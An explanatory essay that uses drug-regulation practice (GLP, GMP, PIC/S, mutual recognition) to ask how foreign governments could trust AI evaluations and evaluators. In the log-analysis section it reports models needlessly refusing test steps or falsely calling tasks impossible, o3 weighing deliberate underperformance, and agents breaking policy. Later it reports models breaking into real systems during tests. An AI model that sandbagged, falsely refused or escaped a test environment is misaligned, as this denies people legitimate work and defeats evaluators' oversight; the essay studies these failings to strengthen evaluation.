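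In a trial against placebo, carelessness usually hurts the company, because if patients forget their tablets, the difference from placebo shrinks and the drug may fail. The same carelessness helps the company when the trial is meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, so ICH asks for special care in running such trials. A test meant to show that an AI model lacks an ability has the same weakness, because a developer that makes little effort to elicit the ability is more likely to get the reassuring result.

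If a trial finds that a new drug performs as well as an old one, it may be that neither worked in that trial. ICH E10 treats this as a question of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. One solution is to add a placebo group. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect.

AI testers could borrow the idea by running the same test on a model known to have the ability, or on human specialists with the same tools. If the specialists also fail, the test is too hard or the set-up is broken, and the new model's failure is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If they succeed, the failure is better evidence, though the new model might still need a different prompt from the one that worked for another model. A foreign official could check a report for this comparison without being able to run the test.

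### Uplift studies

A human uplift study gives more direct evidence about harm than a question-and-answer test, because it measures what people achieve with the model's help. As in a drug trial, researchers can assign people to groups at random and choose the outcome measure in advance. The result also depends on things a benchmark leaves out, such as whether beginners ask useful questions and notice when the model is wrong.

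Good uplift studies are expensive. In the earlier example, 30% of beginners completed a laboratory task with the model and 20% with an internet search. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 people in each group, all of whom would need supervision and laboratory space. With 20 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 27 percentage points. A small study that finds "no significant uplift" may have had little chance of detecting a difference of this size, but a developer could still cite it as reassurance.

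Studies that test an AI model with human volunteers are slow. If one takes six months, the developer may have released a better model before the results appear. For safety, researchers also have to substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones, and their volunteers may be less determined than a real attacker.

These are good reasons not to require an uplift study for every model, but a few large ones could show testers which cheap tests to trust. Suppose researchers ran uplift studies on four models and found that the models with higher virology scores also helped beginners more. That would be some of the evidence ICH wants for a surrogate, and testers could then give more weight to a new model's virology score. They would have to repeat the studies from time to time. ICH cautions that a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another that acts differently, and likewise a model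 that controls laboratory equipment by itself may help people in ways that a chatbot doesn't.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A developer could use one to combine evidence that no single test can provide. For example, it might argue that its model is safe to release because:

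- the tests cover the steps at which beginners usually fail
- the testers tried at least as hard as a likely attacker would
- the safeguards stop most of the dangerous requests
- the company would notice and block someone who got past them

Setting the argument out like this lets a reader see which part is weakest and makes overconfidence easier to spot. If the conclusion needs all four claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. Sometimes the claims support one another instead, so the argument is stronger than any single claim. Good monitoring, for example, may make up for a weak filter.

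The usual objection to a safety case is that the company writing it wants a particular conclusion. The same is true of the clinical overview in a drug dossier, which regulators check against the trial data. A safety case would need a reviewer with similar access and enough expertise to notice what the company had left out. Such reviews take time, and developers release new models every few months. A company could reduce the delay by reusing the parts of the case that haven't changed, but it would have to show that they still apply. An argument that was sound for one model could fail for a new one that is better at getting round its own safeguards.

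A foreign government could also adapt a safety case to its own circumstances, which it can't easily do with a single score. If the developer had tested its filters only in English and most local users write in Swahili, the government might accept the evidence about the model's abilities but question the claim about safeguards. It could then ask the developer to test only the filters again, in Swahili.

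## Good manufacturing and laboratory practice as grounds for believing foreign results

Test results for the Swahili filters would help the government only if it believed that the developer had run the tests as described. A company can describe a sound method and write a clear report of a test it never ran. To deal with this problem, drug regulators set rules for how factories and laboratories work and keep records, and send inspectors to check that they are followed. A small authority that can't send its own inspectors abroad has to decide whether to believe someone else's inspectors.

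### A laboratory that made up results

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest American companies testing drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1976 FDA investigators found serious problems in its records. Staff had replaced dead rats with new ones without recording it, and had reported results for examinations they never carried out. A jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud in 1983. By then regulators in the United States and Canada had spent years working out which of its studies they could still use. Those studies were often for products already on sale.

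FDA responded by publishing rules on good laboratory practice (GLP) in 1978. Under GLP, one scientist, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. The laboratory writes a plan before the study starts and records the reason for any later change. Staff sign and date their observations as they make them, and a quality assurance unit that takes no part in the study checks it while it is under way. Afterwards the laboratory archives the plan, the original data and the samples so that an inspector can reconstruct the study years later.

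These rules make fraud harder but not impossible. Someone who secretly replaces a dead rat also has to falsify the weight charts, feeding records and delivery notes to match. But a laboratory could follow every GLP rule and still use too few rats to detect an effect, so regulators also need guidelines on test methods.

### What GMP requires and what inspectors check

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) has a similar purpose in factories. A company can't find every fault by testing finished tablets, because many tests destroy the tablet. If 1% of the tablets in a large batch contain too little of the drug, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of including none of them. GMP therefore regulates how the company makes each batch.

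For the heart failure tablet, the company must first validate its process by showing that the same settings for mixing, drying and pressing repeatedly produce tablets within the specification. For each batch, workers record the materials, machines, times and measurements, so that someone can later trace a bad tablet to one delivery of powder. A quality unit that doesn't answer to the production manager decides whether the batch may leave the factory. The company must be able to trace every recorded figure to an original reading, and it must keep the readings it rejected.

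GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists six systems that FDA examines in a routine inspection: materials, quality control, production, facilities and equipment, packaging and labelling, and laboratory controls. Much of this work is tracing numbers back to their source. Suppose a batch record states that the tablets contained 99% of the labelled drug. The inspector asks for the instrument's files and finds three measurements, of 93%, 94% and 99%. The company may have had a good reason to discard the first two, such as a leak in the instrument, but it should have investigated and recorded the reason at the time.

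Written procedures are useful only if people follow them. In December 2022 FDA began investigating infections from contaminated eye drops, which had blinded some patients and killed others. According to GAO, the inspectors found that the factory had failed to follow procedures for preventing contamination.

FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers 1,309 inspections by FDA and its foreign partners in the 2025 fiscal year, and 18% of them found problems that called for regulatory action. FDA chooses many of the factories it inspects because it considers them risky, so the rate among all factories is probably lower.

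### Checking a foreign factory from a desk

Suppose the authority with three pharmacists learns that a factory in India makes the heart failure tablet, and that Irish inspectors visited it last year. Under WHO's 2018 guidance, it could use that inspection in a desk assessment, roughly like this:

1. The company applies for an assessment of each site and states in a covering letter that its documents are authentic and correct.
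2. The pharmacist checks who inspected the factory. If no trusted authority has done so, the authority needs to inspect it.
3. The pharmacist looks up the GMP certificate on the Irish authority's website or contacts that authority directly, because the copy came from the company.
4. The pharmacist confirms that the inspectors saw the right building and production line, and that the certificate covers this type of product.
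5. The pharmacist reads the inspection report and the evidence that the company corrected any faults, then looks for later complaints, recalls and warnings from other regulators.
6. The authority weighs the risk to patients and accepts the site, asks for more evidence or arranges a visit.

The evidence required in the fifth step depends on the product. For an injection that the company can't sterilise in its final container, WHO also wants proof that the filling process keeps microbes out.

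Some of the required documents make it harder for a company to show only its best work. The company must supply the complete record of its most recently released batch, so it can't choose which batch to show. A contract laboratory must supply its records of three results that fell outside the specification, including at least one that it attributed to its own error. That record is useful because "laboratory error" is a convenient way to explain an unwanted result.

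But the pharmacist sees only what the Irish inspectors noticed and what the company sent. WHO therefore advises authorities to decide how many desk assessments a site may have before someone must visit it again.

Documents can hide manipulated data. In May 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India, which ran bioequivalence studies, trials that check whether a generic drug reaches the same levels in the blood as the original. They found manipulated heart traces in all nine studies they examined. The traces had little to do with the blood levels, so the main results could still have been right. But the manipulation had gone on for years and involved several staff, so EMA decided it couldn't trust the site's other data either.

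In 2015 EMA recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of generic medicines that lacked adequate evidence from elsewhere, although it had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients or failed to work. Regulators across Europe had accepted studies from this site, and someone reading only the study reports would probably have accepted them too.

### The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme

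A desk assessment depends on the quality of the original inspection, so authorities need a way to judge foreign inspectors. Most of the larger authorities belong to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an informal arrangement between more than 50 authorities that share a GMP guide and train inspectors together.

An authority that wants to join PIC/S submits its laws, procedures and examples of its inspection reports. Assessors from existing members review these, then visit the applicant and watch its inspectors at work in factories. If they find weaknesses, the applicant has to correct them before the members vote. The process can take up to six years. FDA, already an experienced regulator, applied in 2005 and joined in 2011. PIC/S also reassesses its members from time to time.

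PIC/S membership doesn't oblige an authority to accept another member's inspections. When FDA began using more reports from PIC/S members during the COVID-19 pandemic, it combined them with other information instead of substituting them for its own inspections. GAO reports that FDA finds it laborious to use reports from regulators with which it has no mutual recognition agreement, because it has to assess each one individually. One such report was three pages long and had too little detail to be useful.

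The drug industry wants PIC/S members to rely on one another routinely. IFPMA's *Advancing GMP inspection reliance* calls the convergence of rules "a facilitator but not pre-requisite for reliance". It also cites an industry survey in which 80% of inspections at the same site produced redundant findings. This is the view of companies that have to host the inspectors, and even on their figures, one inspection in five found something new. A second inspection that finds nothing new also provides some reassurance about the first.

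### The EU–US agreement on factory inspections

Formal recognition between medicines authorities usually includes factory inspections. According to the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), all current mutual recognition agreements on medicines have provisions on GMP. The agreement between the European Union and the United States is especially informative because the first attempt failed.

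The two sides signed that version in 1998. The general agreement (reproduced in NIST, 1998) did not commit either side to accepting the other's standards. FDA had three years to decide whether the inspection systems of the 15 member states were equivalent to its own. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) found that FDA had about 30 criteria but had not worked out how to apply them. FDA expected to spend about $10 million over four years, including 125 staff-years of work.

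The two sides also defined GMP differently and agreed to keep both definitions. FDA officials said the definitions didn't have to be identical, because they would be judging whole systems. The agreement failed over which countries to include. ECA Academy's *End of TTIP?* reports that after several joint inspections, FDA proposed limiting the agreement to some member states, and the EU refused.

In 2014 the EU and FDA tried again. The EU already had a programme in which inspectors from two countries audit the inspectorate of a third, and it invited FDA to observe. RAPS (2017) reported that FDA first observed British and Norwegian auditors auditing Sweden's inspectorate. The auditors used 78 indicators based on those of PIC/S. FDA staff also accompanied each inspectorate to a factory, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality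 through EU Partnership*.

FDA then did its own assessment. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) lists what each country had to send:

- the audit report
- four inspection reports
- the training files of the inspectors who did those inspections
- procedures for training inspectors and completing reports
- a questionnaire on conflicts of interest
- a list of the factories it supervised

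After receiving the translations, FDA had 70 days to decide whether the authority was "capable". A capable authority needs legal powers, enough resources, trained inspectors and the means to act against a dangerous factory, but its procedures don't have to be identical to FDA's.

The EU had only one authority to assess. It audited FDA in much the same way, compared American GMP requirements with its own, and finished by the middle of 2017. FDA recognised the first eight European authorities that November and the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. The agreement would have lapsed four days later if FDA hadn't finished. The second attempt took about five years and ended 21 years after the first agreement.

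All these countries applied the same EU rules on GMP, but FDA assessed each one because EU law leaves them some discretion in applying it, and its conclusions differed. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* excludes sterile medicines and most biological ones from its recognition of Malta's inspections. From Slovakia, FDA accepts only inspections of factories that make a single synthetic ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. These limits may reflect small inspectorates' lack of experience with certain factories rather than careless work, but FDA could not tell from the common rules alone which inspections it could use. The two definitions of GMP also suggest that two authorities can accept each other's inspections without identical rules, provided that each has checked how the other applies its own.

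Recognition under the agreement means that each side relies only on the factual findings in the other's reports and still decides for itself how to act on them. A European statement of non-compliance takes a factory's products off the EU market, whereas an FDA warning letter is only advisory. Either side may reject a report that contains serious inconsistencies, if it gives its reasons, and may still send its own inspectors. A European authority must be audited again every five or six years to keep its recognition.

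The agreement still has gaps, as EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) and the 2017 text make clear:

| Type of product or inspection | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Routine inspections for most human medicines | Covered for all EU countries since July 2019 |
| Veterinary medicines | Covered since 2023, and for all EU countries since May 2026, except immunological products such as vaccines |
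| Human vaccines and medicines made from plasma | Not covered, but the two sides may add them |
| Gene and cell therapies, and medicines still in trials | Not covered |
| Human blood, tissues and organs | Excluded |
| Inspections before a medicine's approval | One side may ask the other to carry them out |
| Factories in other countries, such as India | Optional. Since October 2025, EU authorities may use FDA's reports case by case |

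The last row matters a great deal, because nearly 40% of the foreign factories that supply the United States are in India and China.

The agreement has saved some inspections. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reported that FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU in the first two years. RAPS gives later figures for inspections under FDA's recognition agreements, which now also cover Switzerland and the United Kingdom: 44 in the 2022 fiscal year, 190 in 2023 and 198 in 2024. The number fell to 61 in 2025, while FDA carried out 1,248 inspections of its own. FDA can use a report only if a partner has recently inspected the factory, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that it trusts its partners less.

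FDA also continues to visit European factories. According to ECA Academy's *More FDA Inspections again*, the agreement would have covered about three quarters of FDA's inspections in the EU in 2023. FDA officials told GAO that they may still visit a factory because the European inspection had a different scope, an informant gave FDA a tip, or the factory makes a product, such as sunscreen, that is a drug in the United States but a cosmetic in Europe.

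None of these counts measures whether medicines are as safe as they would be with more inspections. Abdoo, an FDA official, acknowledged that a National Academies committee had found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work.

### Mutual Acceptance of Data for chemicals

The closest precedent for accepting a foreign test result, as opposed to a foreign inspection, comes from chemicals. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. A member must accept a safety test from another member for use in its own assessment if the test meets these conditions:

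- The laboratory followed an OECD Test Guideline, which sets out how to do that kind of test.
- The laboratory worked under GLP.
- The laboratory belongs to a national monitoring programme, in which government inspectors visit laboratories and audit finished studies.

The OECD strengthened the monitoring requirement in 1989. Experts from other countries now review each national programme about once every ten years and watch its inspectors at work. A regulator in Canada can therefore rely on Portugal's inspectors, whom other countries have checked, without knowing anything about a particular Portuguese laboratory.

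Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and some have, including India, Singapore and South Africa. A new participant must first accept other countries' data, but they have to accept its data only after its monitoring programme has passed a review.

Regulators can accept the same data and still reach different conclusions about a chemical. Suppose a laboratory in India feeds a pesticide to rats for 28 days under the relevant guideline. It finds liver damage at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day and no harm at 10 mg. One regulator divides the harmless dose by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, and sets a safe daily intake of 0.1 mg per kilogram. Another divides it by 300, because 28 days is a short time, and sets about 0.03 mg. A third might ban the pesticide because its farmers rarely have protective clothing.

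OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the OECD's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this down into savings of about €318 million and costs of about €9 million, and adds that companies need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. The estimate is the OECD's assessment of its own work and draws largely on surveys of governments and companies. It covers the whole chemical safety programme, including common report formats and computer methods that replace some tests, so it doesn't isolate the saving from accepting foreign data. That saving is probably large, since a single long animal study can cost millions.

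The obligation also covers only tests that have an OECD guideline, and agreeing on a new guideline can take years. Companies can still submit results from newer kinds of test, but each regulator then has to decide for itself whether the method is sound.

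## Standards of conduct for AI evaluators

A government reading a foreign AI evaluation can't rely on an inspection system like the OECD's for chemical laboratories. To believe that the testers did what they reported, it would want assurance on roughly the points that GMP and GLP cover.

| What the reader needs | Under GMP or GLP | For AI evaluators in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A quality unit separate from the people doing the work | Evaluators' own rules |
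| Access | Inspectors with legal powers to see sites and records | Mostly what the developer agrees to |
| A plan fixed in advance | A written study plan, with a reason for every change | Advice from the Network |
| Complete records | Signed original data in an archive | Good software and methods, but no general duty to keep or show logs |
| Secure facilities | Rules on buildings and equipment | No common rules |
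| Outside inspection | Government inspectors | Proposals |

Drug regulators put little weight on whether a safety study is independent of the drug maker. The company may run the study in its own laboratory, as long as its quality assurance unit takes no part in conducting it. Regulators can accept this because their inspectors may visit and ask for the original readings. AI evaluators face no such inspections, so their own rules put much more weight on independence.

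### AEF-1 and how SecureBio applies it

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published one such set of rules on 4 December 2025. *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* comes with a checklist. The research nonprofit Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organisations.

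SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets the main requirements:

- **Access:** It tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and also asks for one without safety filters. If its access was too limited, it tells readers.
- **Conflicts of interest:** It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money. It discloses which, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
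- **Autonomy:** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its own public reports. The developer sees a report beforehand and can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparency:** It reports the tests, tools, settings and results, and how long it had the model.
- **Sensitive information:** It withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, but developers can't remove unfavourable findings. It also states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

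SecureBio adds its own rules to protect its tests. It keeps a set of tasks that no outsider sees and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. If a model got 85% on the shared tasks and 65% on equally hard private ones, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the shared tasks had leaked into the model's training. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

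The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) links to early uses of AEF-1 by SecureBio, Transluce and METR. Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and nobody outside these organisations appears to check whether they comply, so readers have to trust the answers. The letter calls for such conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced" but doesn't name anyone to enforce them.

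### Conflicts that the checklist can miss

One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months.

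While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there, and METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR did disclose the job talks, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which would seem to cover a job offer. The weakness is in AEF-1's specific questions, and the Forum could fix it by adding two or three more.

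AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly bar control by a rival. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but an official abroad would want to know about the investment before using a Goodfire report that criticizes OpenAI.

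Disclosure helps least with evaluators' fear of losing access. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome report may not get access to the next model, whereas an FDA inspector doesn't need a company's invitation. The Forum's letter calls for companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and for funding that continues after a critical finding. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press, leading developers would pay into a common assessment fund, so that no evaluator depends financially on the company it is assessing. Each developer would still decide which evaluators get access to its models.

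### Access to the model and to the evidence

An evaluator's access largely determines what kind of assessment it can do. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. Because METR disclosed all this, readers can tell that the result depends heavily on information the developer supplied.

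In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

Evaluators may see much more evidence than their readers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose this removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

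These terms did leave room for public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A foreign government reading this review is rather like the three pharmacists who had a certificate but no assessment report. It has a conclusion from a reviewer who saw the evidence, but it can't check much of the reasoning.

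The EU has gone furthest towards requiring AI companies to give evaluators access. Under its code of practice, companies with the riskiest models should let external evaluators test those models free of charge, Fortune (2026) reports. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent those evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

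### Plans and logs

The Network advises evaluators to approve their experiments before starting them, but a foreign reader cannot tell whether they did. An evaluator could address this with little effort by depositing the plan with an AI institute or by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the published one. Neither method would catch an evaluator who ran the test before writing the plan.

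The closest equivalent to GLP's original data is the log, the record of every prompt, answer, command and error message during a test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), is a guide to reading logs systematically. Twelve of its 20 authors work at the UK AI Security Institute and one works at CAISI in the United States. The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build a scanner (a program or AI model that searches for a pattern), check the scanner against human judgement, and use the results.

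In the worked example, testers had models attempt 40 capture-the-flag challenges ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When the testers read some of the logs, they found models declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway, so the scores probably reflected caution as well as ability. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these cases because models phrase refusals in different ways. The testers therefore had an AI model sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

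The scanner agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time. Checking it also revealed a kind of refusal the testers hadn't defined, in which a model gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They widened the definition and tested the new scanner on the same labelled logs. A fresh set of logs would have been a stronger test, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't tune a prompt on the items they use for the final score.

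Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs to check a benchmark in which an agent handles airline customers, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be faulty because of contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or scoring. When they excluded those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded at a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

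That increase implies that the agents averaged under 2% on the faulty tasks, so the faults made nearly all of them look worse. But Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were less likely to find faults that made agents look better than they were. The true correction may therefore be smaller.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally consistent, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into a refund or upgrade that the airline's policy forbade. In other tests, agents found answers to security challenges in online blogs. One log from OpenAI's o3 contained reasoning about whether to answer science questions wrongly on purpose to avoid an expected penalty for doing too well.

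One objection is that an AI model usually has to read the logs, so the marking may still be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specified behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, which seems right for obvious behaviour such as a refusal. The reply is less convincing for subtle behaviour, such as an agent suspecting that it is being tested, which Dubois and colleagues list among their open questions.

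Logs also help a foreign government only if someone it trusts can read them. Developers worry that sharing logs could expose trade secrets, private data and test questions. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. An evaluator could still delete an embarrassing run before handing over the rest, so an inspector would want to compare the logs with billing records or the developer's own count of requests.

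### Secure test environments

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in environments that the testers thought were isolated but were connected to the internet. This is a good reason to set rules for test facilities, because a mistake there can harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

A short set of rules for evaluators could require someone other than the person who built the test environment to try to reach the internet from inside it before each run. The rules could also require an alarm that goes off if any traffic leaves the environment, give a named person the authority to stop the test, and require the evaluator to report any escape within a fixed time.

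### Laboratory accreditation

Many other kinds of laboratory already work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing and calibration in fields from drinking water to concrete. The laboratory must be impartial, employ competent staff, use methods it has shown to work, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test. A national accreditation body sends assessors who read the records and watch staff at work. Accreditation bodies also review one another, so a certificate issued in Kenya can be accepted in Germany.

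ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation covers only the tests it lists. This suits a laboratory that measures lead in water the same way every week, but AI evaluators replace their tests as models improve, and they have no settled method to validate for safeguard or propensity tests. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) may suit them better, because its inspectors check whether a laboratory followed its plan and kept its data, whatever the study was about. ISO/IEC 17025 could still work for stable tasks, such as running a public benchmark under fixed settings.

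### Measuring the same model in several laboratories

Accredited laboratories also have to show that their results agree with other people's. They usually do so through proficiency testing, in which a coordinator sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. The usual score is

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* the accepted value, and *σ* the standard deviation that the coordinator considers acceptable. A *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction means that the laboratory should look for a mistake.

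An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would make a good sample because the downloaded file stays the same for years, whereas a developer can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. Each laboratory can check its copy with a hash. Suppose ten laboratories run the same model on the same 200 tasks with agreed settings, and the accepted value is 60%. If the model has a 60% chance of success on every task, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 57% has a *z* of −0.9, which is no cause for concern. If a laboratory reports 71%, its *z* is 3.1, and the coordinator would ask for its logs and might find that the laboratory had counted runs in which the model cheated.

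A second round could let each laboratory choose its own prompts and tools, to compare their skill at elicitation. The usual scoring would not work for this, because nobody knows the most a model can do, whereas a chemist can add a known amount of lead to a water sample. The laboratory with the outlying 71% may be the best at elicitation. The coordinator could solve this problem by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. The coordinator would then know the right answer and could see which laboratories came close to it without knowing the phrase.

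No one appears to have run such a scheme for AI evaluators. The Network's joint exercises come closest, but they were meant to compare methods, and the coordinators didn't score the institutes against an accepted value. PYMNTS described a NIST programme that uses blind data, but it tests models, not laboratories. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a working group whose first topic is how to compare biological evaluation results (NTI, 2026). The group will draw only on public information and general discussion, so it is unlikely to send anyone a model to measure.

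A proficiency test would cost little compared with the EU and FDA's inspections of each other, and a new institute could take it in its first year. But laboratories tend to take special care with a sample they know is a test, and skill with an open model may not carry over to a more capable closed one. A coordinator also could not circulate the most dangerous biology tasks.

### Proposals to grade and accredit auditors

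Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits. According to Fortune, a paper published with the launch proposes grading audits by four "assurance levels", from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A relying government could use the grade to see how thorough an audit was, but not whether the auditor was competent.

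The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that AI safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have picked. Government institutes are only a partial exception, since Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the British one. Those institutes don't appear to have outside inspectors either, and a foreign government has as much reason to ask how CAISI keeps its logs as to ask how METR keeps its own.

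### Whether accreditation would come too early

Strict accreditation could damage a field this young. Its costs are largely fixed, so if it cost $200,000 a year in staff time and fees, it would take 2% of a $10 million organisation's budget and 20% of a $1 million one's. Large consultancies could afford this, while a university group with a better test might give up. The assessors would have to come from the same small pool as the evaluators, and existing evaluators would probably write the rules, as they did with AEF-1. Authorities can take up to six years to join PIC/S, and an AI method that took that long to approve would be useless by then.

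Pressure to accredit AI evaluators will probably grow. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Without any standard for auditors, a company required to undergo an audit could hire whichever auditor was easiest to please. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

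The objection is much stronger against fixed test methods than against rules of conduct. Keeping complete logs, depositing a plan and disclosing a job offer take little effort and don't stop anyone from inventing a better test. Governments could ask for these from any evaluator whose work they use, large or small, and leave the choice of method open. Security is different, because a careless evaluator endangers outsiders. Inspecting the facility seems justified before an evaluator runs a model with its safeguards off and tells it to attack a network, even if some small groups then have to rent a facility that has already passed.

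## Could common standards for AI evaluation be agreed?

Rules on logs, plans and secure facilities would help a foreign reader most if many evaluators followed the same ones. Setting common rules requires agreement between governments and usually cooperation from companies. Drug regulators have been reaching such agreements through ICH for more than three decades, so its history gives some idea of how long agreement takes and why companies take part.

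### How ICH reached agreement

Regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded ICH in April 1990. A company that wanted to sell a drug in all three regions then often had to repeat studies and prepare three dossiers. According to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training course for patients, the European Commission took the initiative because of the cost of the regions' differing requirements.

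Companies couldn't avoid that cost, because they needed a separate approval in each region. *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Berman, 2012) puts the three regions' share of the drug market at about 90%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can pay either $3 million for a separate dossier in each region, or $3 million for a common dossier plus $500,000 to adapt it for each region. Covering all three regions would cost $9 million with separate dossiers and $4.5 million with a common one, but a company that sells in only one region would gain nothing from the common dossier.

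ICH's members choose new topics once a year. A small group then describes the problem and sets out the costs and benefits of solving it. After that, the work has five steps, which ICH explains in its 30th anniversary publication:

1. Experts from regulators and industry write a text they can all accept.
2. All the members, including industry, agree on the text, and the regulators adopt it as a draft guideline.
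3. Each regulator consults the public in its own region, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect at home.

The CTD took about 13 years to get through this process, counting from the founding of ICH in 1990 to the format becoming compulsory in two of the three regions. DIA Global Forum's *How Did We Get Here?* dates the first work on it to 1989, which is probably slightly too early, since ICH didn't exist yet. ICH's *Organisation of the Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals* (2000) dates the final text to 8 November 2000. PharmaVoice (2001) reported that Europe and Japan would require the format by July 2003, while the United States would only encourage it, because Congress would have to change the law to make it compulsory.

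The day after the CTD was finished, FDA commissioner Henney (2000) said in *The Common Technical Document* that ICH had harmonised more than 45 topics. She described the CTD's original goal as making applications simpler to submit, and mentioned closer cooperation between reviewers only as a possible result. Reliance thus benefited from a format that regulators had agreed on mainly for another reason.

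She also warned that harmonisation was expensive and took a lot of staff time. Before the pandemic, ICH's experts met twice a year for a week at a time, and attendance grew to about 500 people. Several participants say these meetings built trust, partly through conversations after hours. Exchanging drafts only by email might have produced the same guidelines without building as much trust.

### Who wrote the rules

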